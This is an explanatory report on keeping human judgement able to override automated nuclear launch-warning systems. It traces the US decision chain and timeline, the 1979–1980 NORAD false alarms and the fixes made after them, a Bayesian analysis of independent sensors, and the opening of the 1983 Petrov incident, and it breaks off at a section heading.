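# Keeping independent experts able to override automated launch systems

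## How a missile warning becomes a launch decision, and where people can stop it

An automated launch system is a chain of sensors, computers and procedures for launching missiles, in which machines do some or all of the detecting, assessing or firing. The best-documented example is the US system for defending against nuclear attack. Infrared satellites and ground radars watch for missiles, computers turn their signals into a warning, and officers in a few command posts assess it. The president can then order US missiles to be fired before any enemy warhead lands. Air-defence batteries use shorter chains of the same kind to target aircraft and missiles overhead.

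Such warnings are sometimes wrong. Several times during the Cold War, the US system reported attacks that were not happening, and the people on shift had to work out that the reports were false. An override is a person rejecting, halting or reversing what the automated system reports or is about to do. It is most valuable when it is based on independent judgement, meaning that the person uses evidence the system did not produce and is free to contradict the system. The people who know most about how the system can fail are often the system designers, the military or contractor engineers who specified, built or programmed it.

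### Following one warning

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, set out minute by minute what would happen if Russia fired intercontinental missiles at the United States.

About a minute after launch, satellites detect the rockets' hot exhaust, and computers compare that heat with records of earlier launches, but the match can never be perfect. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar infrared signals, and that a detector sensitive enough to miss no launch will pick up many of them too. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined the 2011 rules of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces. Those rules treat the rate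 of false reports as adjustable, but still state that the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

The first people in the chain are the operators who monitor these signals. The BBC's *'Sparring in space'* describes a drill at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where one operator shouts "Launch Iran" and the rest of the room repeats it back. Operators can stop a false alarm by not releasing the report or by cancelling it straight afterwards, but the incentives favour sending it. Under the 2011 rules for regional missile warning, failing to report a real launch counts as a "mission failure", while an operator can withdraw a false report with a cancellation message. The same rules require operators to take two separate actions to send a warning in peacetime, but let the site commander cut this to one in a crisis, when a false report would do the most harm.

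The report then reaches the duty officers, who must first judge whether the warning is real. The most important of them work at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings for North America. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) reported that the NORAD command director at the time contacted the sensor sites directly, then quickly told the other command posts whether the launch threatened the continent. Blair's timeline gives the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM until about four minutes after launch to state their confidence in the threat as none, medium or high. If they answer "none", nobody alerts the president. Duty officers can stop the process here without any control over the missiles, because it goes no further without a positive assessment. To help them decide, the system looks for confirmation from a second kind of sensor that works on a different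 physical principle, a rule officially called dual phenomenology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

The command posts discuss doubtful signals on a conference line. In 1980 the four posts were NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC, which held the bombers and land-based missiles until 1992), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers decide whether a signal is a threat. If NORAD's commander thinks it might be, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference adds the president.

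The lowest level of conference handled nearly all the warnings. Between January 1979 and June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences, plus 147 about signals that might have threatened North America. Only four events went up to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers. No missile attack conference had ever met when the senators reported. Of the four events, one was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and one was a Soviet training exercise with real submarine missiles. The other two began inside the warning system itself, when simulated attack data got into NORAD's computer in November 1979 and when a computer chip failed in June 1980. The names of the conferences have since changed, and Hayes found no public figures of this kind for recent years.

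NORAD's commander can stop the chain here by declaring that there is no threat. This ends the assessment, but actions it has already set off may continue for a time. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no missiles were coming, because take-off was part of the standard reaction to a threat assessment conference. The flight did no harm, but an override has to reach every part of the chain that has already started responding.

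If confidence is medium or high, the command posts call the president. Machines contribute little at this step beyond the screen display and the predicted points of impact. The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options for striking back. Other senior advisers join if they can get on the line in time, though according to Blair they sometimes fail to do so in exercises and real events. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president can stop the process here by giving no order, and needs nobody's agreement to do so. Everyone else on the call can only try to persuade the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing on launch authority, neither the military nor Congress can overrule a presidential order to launch, although officers may question whether it is legal.

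A president who decides to fire reads out a code to prove their identity. The Pentagon's war room then turns the decision into a coded message and broadcasts it to submarines, bombers and missile crews. The message is about 150 characters long, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). It contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons, but not the reason for the order. Mistakes can also happen at this stage. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM staff re-sent a practice launch order as a real one.

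The last people in the chain are the crews. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Each crew compares the codes in the launch order with codes from a locked safe, enters the plan into a computer, and turns its keys at the set time. The missiles fire once two of the five crews have turned their keys, so, as Knight-Boyle points out, six of the ten officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead. The crews would also have little reason to refuse, because they sit underground, cannot see the warning, and can check only that the order is authentic. After launch, nobody can recall or disarm a land-based or submarine missile. Bombers allow more time to cancel an attack, since Blair estimates that those based in the United States would need eight to twelve hours to release their weapons.

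Stopping a launch therefore gets harder with every step. An operator at Buckley can end a false alarm by not pressing a button. Once the order reaches the silos, at least four of the five crews would have to refuse separately, without any evidence that something is wrong.

### Consent, veto and no human

Automated launch systems differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A system that requires consent does not fire until a person approves, while one that allows a veto fires unless a person stops it. In the most automated arrangement, no person takes part after someone has switched the system on. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out the military terms for these arrangements. A human "in the loop" must choose and authorise the target, a human "on the loop" can only step in to halt an action, and in a fully automated system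 the human is out of the loop.

US nuclear forces work by consent, meaning that a person must approve a launch. According to their governments' public statements, the nuclear forces of Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan do too. The Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass on a retaliatory order after the leadership had died, is harder to classify. In most accounts, the last people in the chain are a small bunker crew, which makes it a weak form of consent. An air-defence battery such as the American Patriot works by veto in its automatic mode, so the computer selects and engages targets unless the crew stops it.

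These labels describe only the last step, and a system that requires human consent at the top can be close to automatic lower down. Hart and Goldwater report that until June 1980 the duty officer at SAC had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of missile attack. A person gave the order, but the instructions left the officer nothing to judge, so in practice a warning on the display was enough to get the engines started. SAC changed the rule after the false alerts. A veto has a similar weakness. If the time allowed for stopping the machine is shorter than the time a person needs to understand what it is doing, the system works in practice as if no human were involved.

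Much therefore depends on how long the person actually gets.

### The time budget

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Blair's timeline gives a fairly exact breakdown of those minutes.

| Step | Minutes after launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0–1 | 1 |
| Duty officers assess it and state their confidence | 1–4 | 3 |
| Command posts reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | 5 |
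| Head of STRATCOM briefs the president | 9–10 | 1 |
| President deliberates | 10–17 | 7 |
| President gives the order and proves identity | 17–18 | 1 |
| War room writes and sends the message | 18–20 | 2 |
| Crews check the order and unlock the missiles | 20–22 | 2 |
| Land-based missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 5 |
| Margin, if the first warheads take 30 minutes and not 27 | 27–30 | 3 |

Of the 30 minutes, ten pass before the president can start to think, ten are needed to carry out the order, and three are margin, which leaves seven for the decision. This is consistent with the estimate of "less than 10 minutes" that both Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service repeat. In a 1975 RAND study published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision, which is at least in the same range as the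 ten minutes allowed here for carrying out the order.

Some of these times are less certain than others. Finding the president takes up to five minutes, so deliberation could last twelve minutes instead of seven if the president is found immediately. The timing of the radar evidence matters more. In Blair's timeline, ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. The president could therefore know from the start of deliberation whether radar confirms the satellite warning, or find out with only two minutes left. In 1985 Air & Space Forces Magazine described a practice of taking no significant action until a second source had confirmed the sighting, except when there was early and substantial evidence from a single source.

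A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would take half as long to arrive, about 15 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. At Blair's pace, the steps before and after the president's deliberation take 20 minutes, so the full sequence does not fit. A faster sequence could fit in theory. If the president picks up at minute 4 and the briefing takes one minute, five minutes have passed. Proving the president's identity takes another half a minute. Knight-Boyle allows at least one minute for sending the order and at least two for the crews to act on it, and the missiles need five more to leave. These steps total 13.5 minutes, which leaves a minute and a half to decide. The president would have 8.5 minutes if the aim were only to send the order before a warhead destroys the command post, with submarines at sea to carry it out. There may also be no warning. Blair thought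 that stealthy cruise missiles from Russian submarines off the coast would probably escape detection until they hit.

These calculations all assume launch on warning, the policy or option of firing nuclear missiles after the system detects an attack but before any warhead lands. Without it, the deadline mostly disappears, because a president willing to wait for the first explosions can also wait for better evidence. A SAC history of 1968, held in the National Security Archive's documents, favoured a "fire on warning doctrine" as the answer to submarine attacks on the silos, and the option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. According to the research blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the Soviet Union instead planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived, and an alarm from its warning system would at most have led to a preliminary command that made retaliation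 possible.

Experts disagree about whether the United States should keep the option to launch on warning, largely because they disagree about the value of its silo-based missiles. Former defence secretary William Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina, whose case Knight-Boyle reviews, would give up the option and take the silo missiles off alert. They argue that deterrence does not require an immediate response and that more time makes a war by mistake less likely. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that this could backfire, because in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. But Weaver also thinks that launch on warning matters mainly in a surprise attack, when few submarines are at sea and no bombers are on alert. A false alarm on a quiet day would look the same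 as a surprise attack, so the short deadline would apply when the warning is most likely to be wrong. The president can always choose to wait, although former CIA director Michael Hayden has described the chain as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

### What an override needs

On Blair's timeline, the duty officers have about three minutes to judge a warning and the president has about seven. To judge it well, they need evidence from a source other than the machine that raised the alarm, and they need to know how that machine works and how it fails. They also need enough time to consider the evidence in light of that knowledge, the authority to say no and have the refusal take effect, and practice, because nobody learns to contradict a computer for the first time during an apparent missile attack.

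The US chain divides evidence, authority, practice and technical knowledge among different people. Duty officers see the sensor data and handle odd signals every day, but they have only minutes and can only report upwards. The president has all the authority, but probably the least knowledge of the machine and the least practice with it. Launch crews rehearse constantly but see none of the evidence. System designers may know better than anyone why a display is showing two missiles and then two hundred, but they do not appear anywhere in Blair's timeline. When a chip failed at NORAD in June 1980, computer specialists from government and industry traced the fault, but only after the alerts were over.

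## Evidence that does not pass through the same computer

The duty officers who handled the alarms of June 1980 did not know that a chip had failed, but they worked out that there was no attack, mostly because they could see data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

Dual phenomenology, the rule that both satellites and radars should detect an attack, provides part of this protection. A hot spot that resembles a rocket's exhaust will not usually produce a radar track, so a false alarm from one sensor is unlikely to appear on the other. But using two kinds of sensor helps little if a single computer processes the data from both and produces the only display anyone sees.

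How sensor data reaches the command posts therefore matters as much as the physics of the sensors. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the Pave Paws coastal radars, which watch for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four command posts. NORAD, one of the four, also sent its own analysis to the other three. A duty officer at SAC could compare two displays of the same submarine attack, one computed directly from the sensor data and one computed by NORAD. But the BMEWS radars, which would be the first to track intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts saw their data only after NORAD's computers had processed it.

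Separate wiring does not correct a sensor's error. On 3 October 1979, one of three west coast radars indicated with high confidence that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo on the nuclear war plan by the White House military aide William Odom (1979). The object was a spent rocket body, and a direct line from that radar to every command post would only have spread the error. A second sensor can expose a false alarm by detecting nothing, but it is less help when the missiles are real. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles in a training exercise, and the possible tracks of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). The officers had to judge where a real missile was going.

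### A realistic attack on every screen

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed what looked like a full Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The data came from a simulated attack, meant for testing software, that had got into the live system.

Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the same attack appeared at all four command posts, and that it resembled the real attack officers expected, with missiles heading for command centres, bomber bases and silos. If the posts had only compared screens, they would have found that they agreed, because all four were showing the same computer's mistake.

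In a report that Odom forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter what had revealed the error. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, but officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because they had direct lines from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

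Brown reported that officials judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Wright adds that bomber crews went to their aircraft, whereas Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown had an interest in making the episode look well handled, and ended his report with points to stress to Congress and the press. But Wright and Brown agree on the main point, that the warning centre was in touch with the radar sites and the radars were not detecting an attack.

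Nobody established exactly how the test data had crossed into the live system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the failure could not be reproduced, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds.

Test data got out again on 5 and 6 March 1980. In the second case, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and simulated data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) explains why this caused no trouble. The organisers had told every user about the test 72 hours in advance, switched on warning lights at NORAD, and kept the users on an open voice line, so they all knew immediately what had gone wrong. Evidence that a computer is wrong can come from a person as well as a sensor, because a phone call from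 someone who knows about the test reaches the duty officer without going through the computer.

### The night of 3 June 1980

The June 1980 alarms are better documented. Pavel Podvig, who runs the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reconstructed them in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), using the senators' report and several declassified papers. The most useful of these are Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (1980), and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The times below are Podvig's, in Eastern Daylight Time.

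| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | A Pentagon display shows missiles marked as no threat, then clears within seconds |
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later many more (200, by Brown's account) |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
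| 02:29 | SAC changes its alert posture, probably the order to shut down engines |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
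| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally answers "no" |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Brown's memo adds that, shortly after the 02:39 conference began, a display showed that 220 intercontinental missiles had already landed. Anyone who could look out of a window should have been able to tell that this was false.

The sources disagree on some points. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC telephoned NORAD as soon as its display lit up and was told that NORAD had no sign of any launch. No other account mentions this call, so SAC may have started its engines before calling or after getting this answer. The senators also wrote that SAC's display cleared before the crews shut down, but Brown's memo mentions neither event. According to the senators, the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had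 confirmed that there was no threat. In the talking paper's timeline, it took off three minutes before NORAD's formal answer, though eleven minutes after NORAD had first assessed the data as false.

The biggest disagreement is over the threat assessment conference. According to the senators, the Pentagon's duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. Brown told Carter that the officers used it to ask NORAD for an assessment. According to the talking paper, NORAD had already made that assessment nine minutes earlier. Podvig finds the senators' version far too generous. If the officers at every post already knew the data were false, they had no obvious reason to use a procedure that put aircraft into the air.

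### Three reasons not to believe the display

Air Force personnel told the senators' staff that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons.

One reason to doubt the warning was that no sensor had detected a missile. According to Brown's memo, officers noticed this quickly because the sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so anyone who saw 200 missiles displayed could also see that neither the satellites nor the radars had reported them. The displayed missiles also followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. Their number jumped from two to 200, then they vanished and came back as a different type. Finally, when SAC's display showed its first missiles, the other command posts' displays showed none.

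Only the sensor evidence would have given officers reason to doubt the alarm of the previous November. Engineers had designed that simulation to look like an attack, so its numbers made sense, and every post received the same ones. Officers had the other two reasons for doubt in June because the fault happened to be random. If it had added the same believable number to every message, they would have had only the satellites and radars to check against. The direct sensor lines are therefore the most valuable of the three safeguards, because they do not depend on the computer failing in an obvious way.

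NORAD's display received the warning data by a different route from the displays at SAC and the Pentagon, so it never showed the false missiles. NORAD's officers could therefore say with confidence that nothing was coming. But the separate route also meant that they could not see what the other displays were showing, and could not explain the false warning.

### Why the alert lasted half an hour

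The officers had the right answer within minutes, yet SAC did not end its alert until 33 minutes after its display first showed missiles, partly because the fault kept producing new alarms. When the first false missiles disappeared from SAC's display, others replaced them, and the Pentagon's display first showed an attack twelve minutes after SAC's did. The officers had to check each new alarm even though the previous one had been false.

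The posts also kept looking for the source of the data after deciding it was wrong. None of their procedures seems to have allowed an officer to declare the display broken and stop there. Podvig suggests that an option such as "I don't trust this thing" might have helped, but the checklist did not have one and the operators apparently did not feel free to add it. The steps on the checklist escalated to a larger conference with more senior people and more automatic actions. SAC ran its own alert procedure in parallel and ended it separately.

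The news that the sensors had seen nothing also had to reach the White House. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, described how Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems were not reporting any launches. Gates placed this in November 1979, but Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, places it on 3 June 1980, when the alarm did begin in the middle of the night in Washington. On either date, evidence from outside the faulty chain stopped the call to the president.

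The same fault came back on the afternoon of 6 June, after NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June arrangement to try to reproduce the error. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. NORAD gave its formal "no" after three and a half minutes, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June, and the conference ended half a minute later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that the conference never rose to the level that brought in senior officers.

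SAC's crews still started their engines two minutes after the first false missiles appeared, and SAC did not end its alert for another 15 minutes. Podvig finds this hard to defend, because by then everybody knew that the system was generating false messages. The senators did not regard the engine starts as a mistake on either day. Bombers need several minutes to escape an attack on their bases, and starting an engine is easy to undo. That argument is reasonable for the first two minutes but weaker for the 13 minutes that SAC waited after the conference ended on 6 June.

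### A line test that looked like an attack

The June alarms came from messages that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, so a single wrong digit could turn a line test into a report of an attack. A multiplexer, the device that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages, developed a fault and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

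Nothing downstream caught the error. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, blamed insufficient software checking of outgoing messages and classed the November and June failures as preventable. This places the fault in the design rather than the chip, since chips eventually fail and a better design would have stopped a failed one from causing a false attack warning.

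NORAD and the Air Force made several changes to the system that together addressed most of what had gone wrong in June.

- The line-check message took on a different format, one with no space for a number of missiles. A corrupted test could no longer pass for an attack report.
- NORAD gained a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out. According to the GAO, NORAD's commander also began to release all outgoing warnings.
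- New software compared each message as it left with the data that had gone into it. The engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman helped to design a further check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and the receiver calculates it again. If the two differ, something has altered the message on the way. The sender has to calculate the number before the message reaches the faulty part, because otherwise the check will confirm the wrong data.
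- SAC's duty officer could no longer, under most conditions, alert the crews on the strength of NORAD's display alone. The talking paper sets out the new rule: SAC would wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence, or until data arrived directly from the sensors.
- The command posts kept a secure telephone line open between them. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated on 5 June describes the line as a way to pass on information immediately, overriding false computer reports if necessary.

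The telephone line is the simplest of these changes. The posts were supposed to be using it by 6 June, which may be why NORAD's answer came much sooner that afternoon. SAC still started its engines because the rule requiring the duty officer to do so was still in force, and better evidence changes what happens only if the procedure lets the officer act on it.

A software fix installed after 3 June also failed to catch the error on 6 June, so NORAD moved the warning messages to a backup computer. Brown told Carter that this machine used completely different hardware and software, which made it unlikely to share the fault. The switch left NORAD without some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail.

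The GAO told Congress in 1985 that false reports were continuing, and complained that the computers at NORAD and the other command posts did not process data identically. That difference can help people catch errors, because two programs that handle the same data differently are less likely to make the same mistake. But the programs will also sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, and an officer with three minutes may not be able to tell whether a disagreement means one of them has made an error.

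### Tracing the fault

Finding the cause took far longer than the alert had lasted. A team from Brown's staff and the Joint Chiefs spent 5 June at SAC and NORAD. By 7 June, four days after the alert, Brown could tell Carter that one multiplexer had caused all the incidents, including a six-second flash of false missiles on 28 May that nobody had acted on. A week later, an assistant secretary of defense sent a third progress report, *False Missile Alerts* (1980). According to the National Security Archive, a task force had by then identified a particular chip as the most likely cause, though not with complete certainty. On 12 July Brown reported that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

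Hart and Goldwater list the organisations that did the work. Ford Aerospace and NORAD's own systems engineers analysed the June failures and concluded that the chip, part number 74175, had caused them. Silver tarnish on its pins was a possible explanation, but Texas Instruments, Hauser Labs in Boulder and the Air Force Academy's chemistry laboratories each examined the chip and ruled the tarnish out. Honeywell checked the configuration of its computers. The Air Force's communications command inspected more than 3,000 wires in over 400 circuits and corrected errors in the wiring and its documentation. When the senators reported in October, the defence contractor Teledyne Brown Engineering was still auditing how the programs fitted together, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was studying weaknesses in how people and machines worked together.

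Podvig notes that a chip that inserts 2s does not explain the six missiles on the Pentagon's display on 6 June, or the 9,000 that the reserve centre saw on 28 May. Not all of the investigators were independent. Ford Aerospace was examining a fault in the system's communications segment, for which, according to the GAO, it had supplied the hardware and part of the software. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written shortly after the second alarm, Odom argued that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the failures alone, and asked for an outside commission. Odom's motive was partly political, as he also hoped that a commission would quieten the administration's critics.

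To reject the alarm, the officers needed to know only that the display disagreed with the sensors and that the sensors were working. They did not need to know which chip had failed, and a specialist on the telephone at 02:25 could hardly have identified it before the alert ended.

### What a silent sensor is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far such a disagreement should change an officer's mind. It starts from the odds that an alarm is real and multiplies them by a ratio:

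odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence in a real attack ÷ chance of it in a false alarm)

In 1979 the command posts evaluated 78 events that might have threatened North America. Nobody knows the true chance of a Soviet attack in any one year. If, for illustration, it was 1 in 10,000, and a real attack would have produced one more such event, the chance that any given alarm was real was about 1/10,000 divided by 78, or 1 in 780,000.

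The officer now checks a second sensor, which would miss a real attack 1 time in 100. It shows nothing, as it almost certainly would if the alarm were false, so the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of 100, to about 1 in 78 million.

Suppose instead that both sensors send their data through the same computer, and that one time in ten a fault in that computer leaves the second display blank whatever the sensor detects. In a real attack, the display would then be blank 10.9 per cent of the time, which is 10 per cent from the fault plus 1 per cent of the remaining 90. A blank display would therefore reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of only about nine, to 1 in 7 million.

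The shared computer does more harm when the second display agrees with the first. An independent sensor would confirm a false alarm only by coincidence, such as by detecting an unrelated missile test. Wright puts Soviet tests in the early 1980s at 50 to 60 a year, which gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of a launch in any given ten minutes. At that rate, agreement from an independent sensor raises the odds of a real attack almost a thousandfold, to about 1 in 790. If the computer copies its own false attack onto the second display one time in ten, agreement raises the odds only about tenfold, to 1 in 79,000. An officer who wrongly believed the displays were independent would overestimate the danger a hundredfold. In November 1979, the displays at the four command posts were all copies of NORAD's warning, so their agreement added no evidence of an attack.

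An unchecked alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. If the chance of attack during a two-week crisis is 1 in 100, and about three alarms arrive in that time, as they would at the 1979 rate, each has about a 1 in 300 chance of being real.

| What the officer sees | Chance of a real attack, calm year | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm alone | 1 in 780,000 | 1 in 300 |
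| An independent sensor is silent | 1 in 78 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| A sensor on the same computer is silent | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| A sensor on the same computer agrees | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 31 |
| An independent sensor agrees | 1 in 790 | 3 in 4 |

The machines and the evidence are identical in both columns. In the calm year, even two independent sensors that agree are almost certainly both wrong, but in the crisis they are probably right. A missile test during the crisis could persuade a careful officer that a war had started. Wright thinks low tension helped in November 1979 because it made people sceptical of the warning from the beginning, and he quotes William Perry asking what would have happened if the glitches had come during the Cuban missile crisis.

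Most of the 78 events also looked nothing like a mass attack. NORAD told the senators that its equipment generated false information two or three times a year. If three false alarms a year is the right comparison for a screen full of missiles, the starting chance in a calm year rises to 1 in 30,000. The second sensor is just as useful, because the rule multiplies the officer's starting odds by the same ratio, whatever they are.

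### Judgement or checklist

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980. The machines had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it", and nobody did anything irreversible. Podvig draws nearly the opposite lesson, because the operators could see from the sensors that no attack was under way and still gave a great deal of weight to a display of random numbers. Podvig thinks that neither of the June missile display conferences should have taken place, and that the episode shows how easily people follow a checklist instead of their judgement.

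The senators have the better evidence on whether the attack was real. According to the talking paper, NORAD reported no detections three minutes after the first false display and assessed the data as false at 02:40. Brown's memo records only one NORAD assessment, late in the incident, but Brown also wrote that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning. NORAD and the Pentagon produced these accounts after everyone knew the alarm was false, but the accounts fit what Air Force personnel told the senators' staff. Podvig is right about how the next steps were decided. The engine starts, the conferences and the aircraft over the Pacific all followed from procedures, which continued to drive the response after the officers had stopped believing the display.

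Officers did sometimes depart from the checklist. When the west coast radar reported a missile in October 1979, the Pentagon's duty officer was technically required to start a conference call with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to Odom, the officers considered placing the call but did not. They did less than the rules required because they doubted the warning, which is what Podvig would have liked to see in June.

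The senators had doubts about checklists too. They accepted that officers under extreme pressure need steps that someone has thought out in advance, but asked whether any list could cover every situation, and whether training struck the right balance between following the list and using judgement. They left both questions open. What worried them most was the confusion after the June alarm, because a real attack might begin with stray data that an enemy had put into the system. (For a similar reason, they wanted one command to go on assessing attacks and a different one to respond.)

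Podvig points out that this worry could change how an officer interprets a computer malfunction. Normally, signs of a malfunction suggest that an attack is less likely. An officer trained to treat a malfunction as a possible first step in an attack would no longer find those signs reassuring, and might even think an attack more likely because of them. The officer would still have the direct sensor lines, but would have a reason to distrust them as well.

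## What Stanislav Petrov knew in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a control centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. Within minutes it reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

The American officers of 1979 and 1980 had checked a faulty display against working sensors. Petrov could not do this, because the error began in the only sensor able to detect a missile so soon after launch. But he knew the warning system unusually well, since his main job was to improve its software.

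### An engineer on the night shift

Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes Petrov as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time fine-tuning the programs of Oko, the Soviet system of early-warning satellites. He regularly took 12-hour shifts at its control centre, Serpukhov-15, to keep up with how the system was working. According to the London think tank Chatham House, he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks.

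Petrov had also written some of the rules for the shift. He wrote the instructions for the technical staff, according to Libak's *Nuclear War* (2004), an article based on an interview with Petrov, and the emergency protocol itself, according to a Knight Ridder news service interview printed in the Sun Journal. Libak adds that Petrov was filling in for a friend that night.

His training is less clear. Petrov told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. The Sun Journal describes him as a military engineer who trained in Kiev and was on course to become a general. Bruce Blair, who had met Petrov, thought his habits set him apart. Chatham House quotes Blair's view that Petrov had not been conditioned to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment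 as final.

### How Oko detected a launch

Soviet radars could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon, which left at most 15 minutes before it landed. The satellites were meant to extend the warning to about 30 minutes. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) describe nine satellites on long elliptical orbits that took turns watching the American missile fields from 32,000 km above northern Europe.

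From there, the missile fields lay near the edge of the Earth's disc, so a rising missile soon appeared against black space instead of bright ground. A filter passed only a narrow band of infrared light, probably at 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust glow strongly. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb this light. Sunlight reflected from the ground had to cross a lot of atmosphere to reach a satellite near the horizon, so little of it got through.

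The disadvantage was a delay, because the atmosphere also hid the missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 km at the shorter wavelength, or 30 to 40 km at the longer one. Forden and colleagues say the designers gave up seeing the first minute or so of a missile's flight in exchange for fewer false alarms.

American satellites discarded most of the background before sending data down, but according to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet ones sent essentially all their raw data to the ground. There a computer called the M-10 calculated each missile's type, path and point of impact. Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the Soviet satellites also carried smaller telescopes, some of them probably for visible light, which gave operators a separate picture to examine. Data from one satellite could therefore reach Petrov either through the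 computer's calculations or through people looking at images.

Oko had a poor record. The Kometa institute developed it, and it began limited operations in 1978. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites had blown up in this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military nevertheless put the system on combat duty in 1982, a year before the alarm.

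### Sunlight off high clouds

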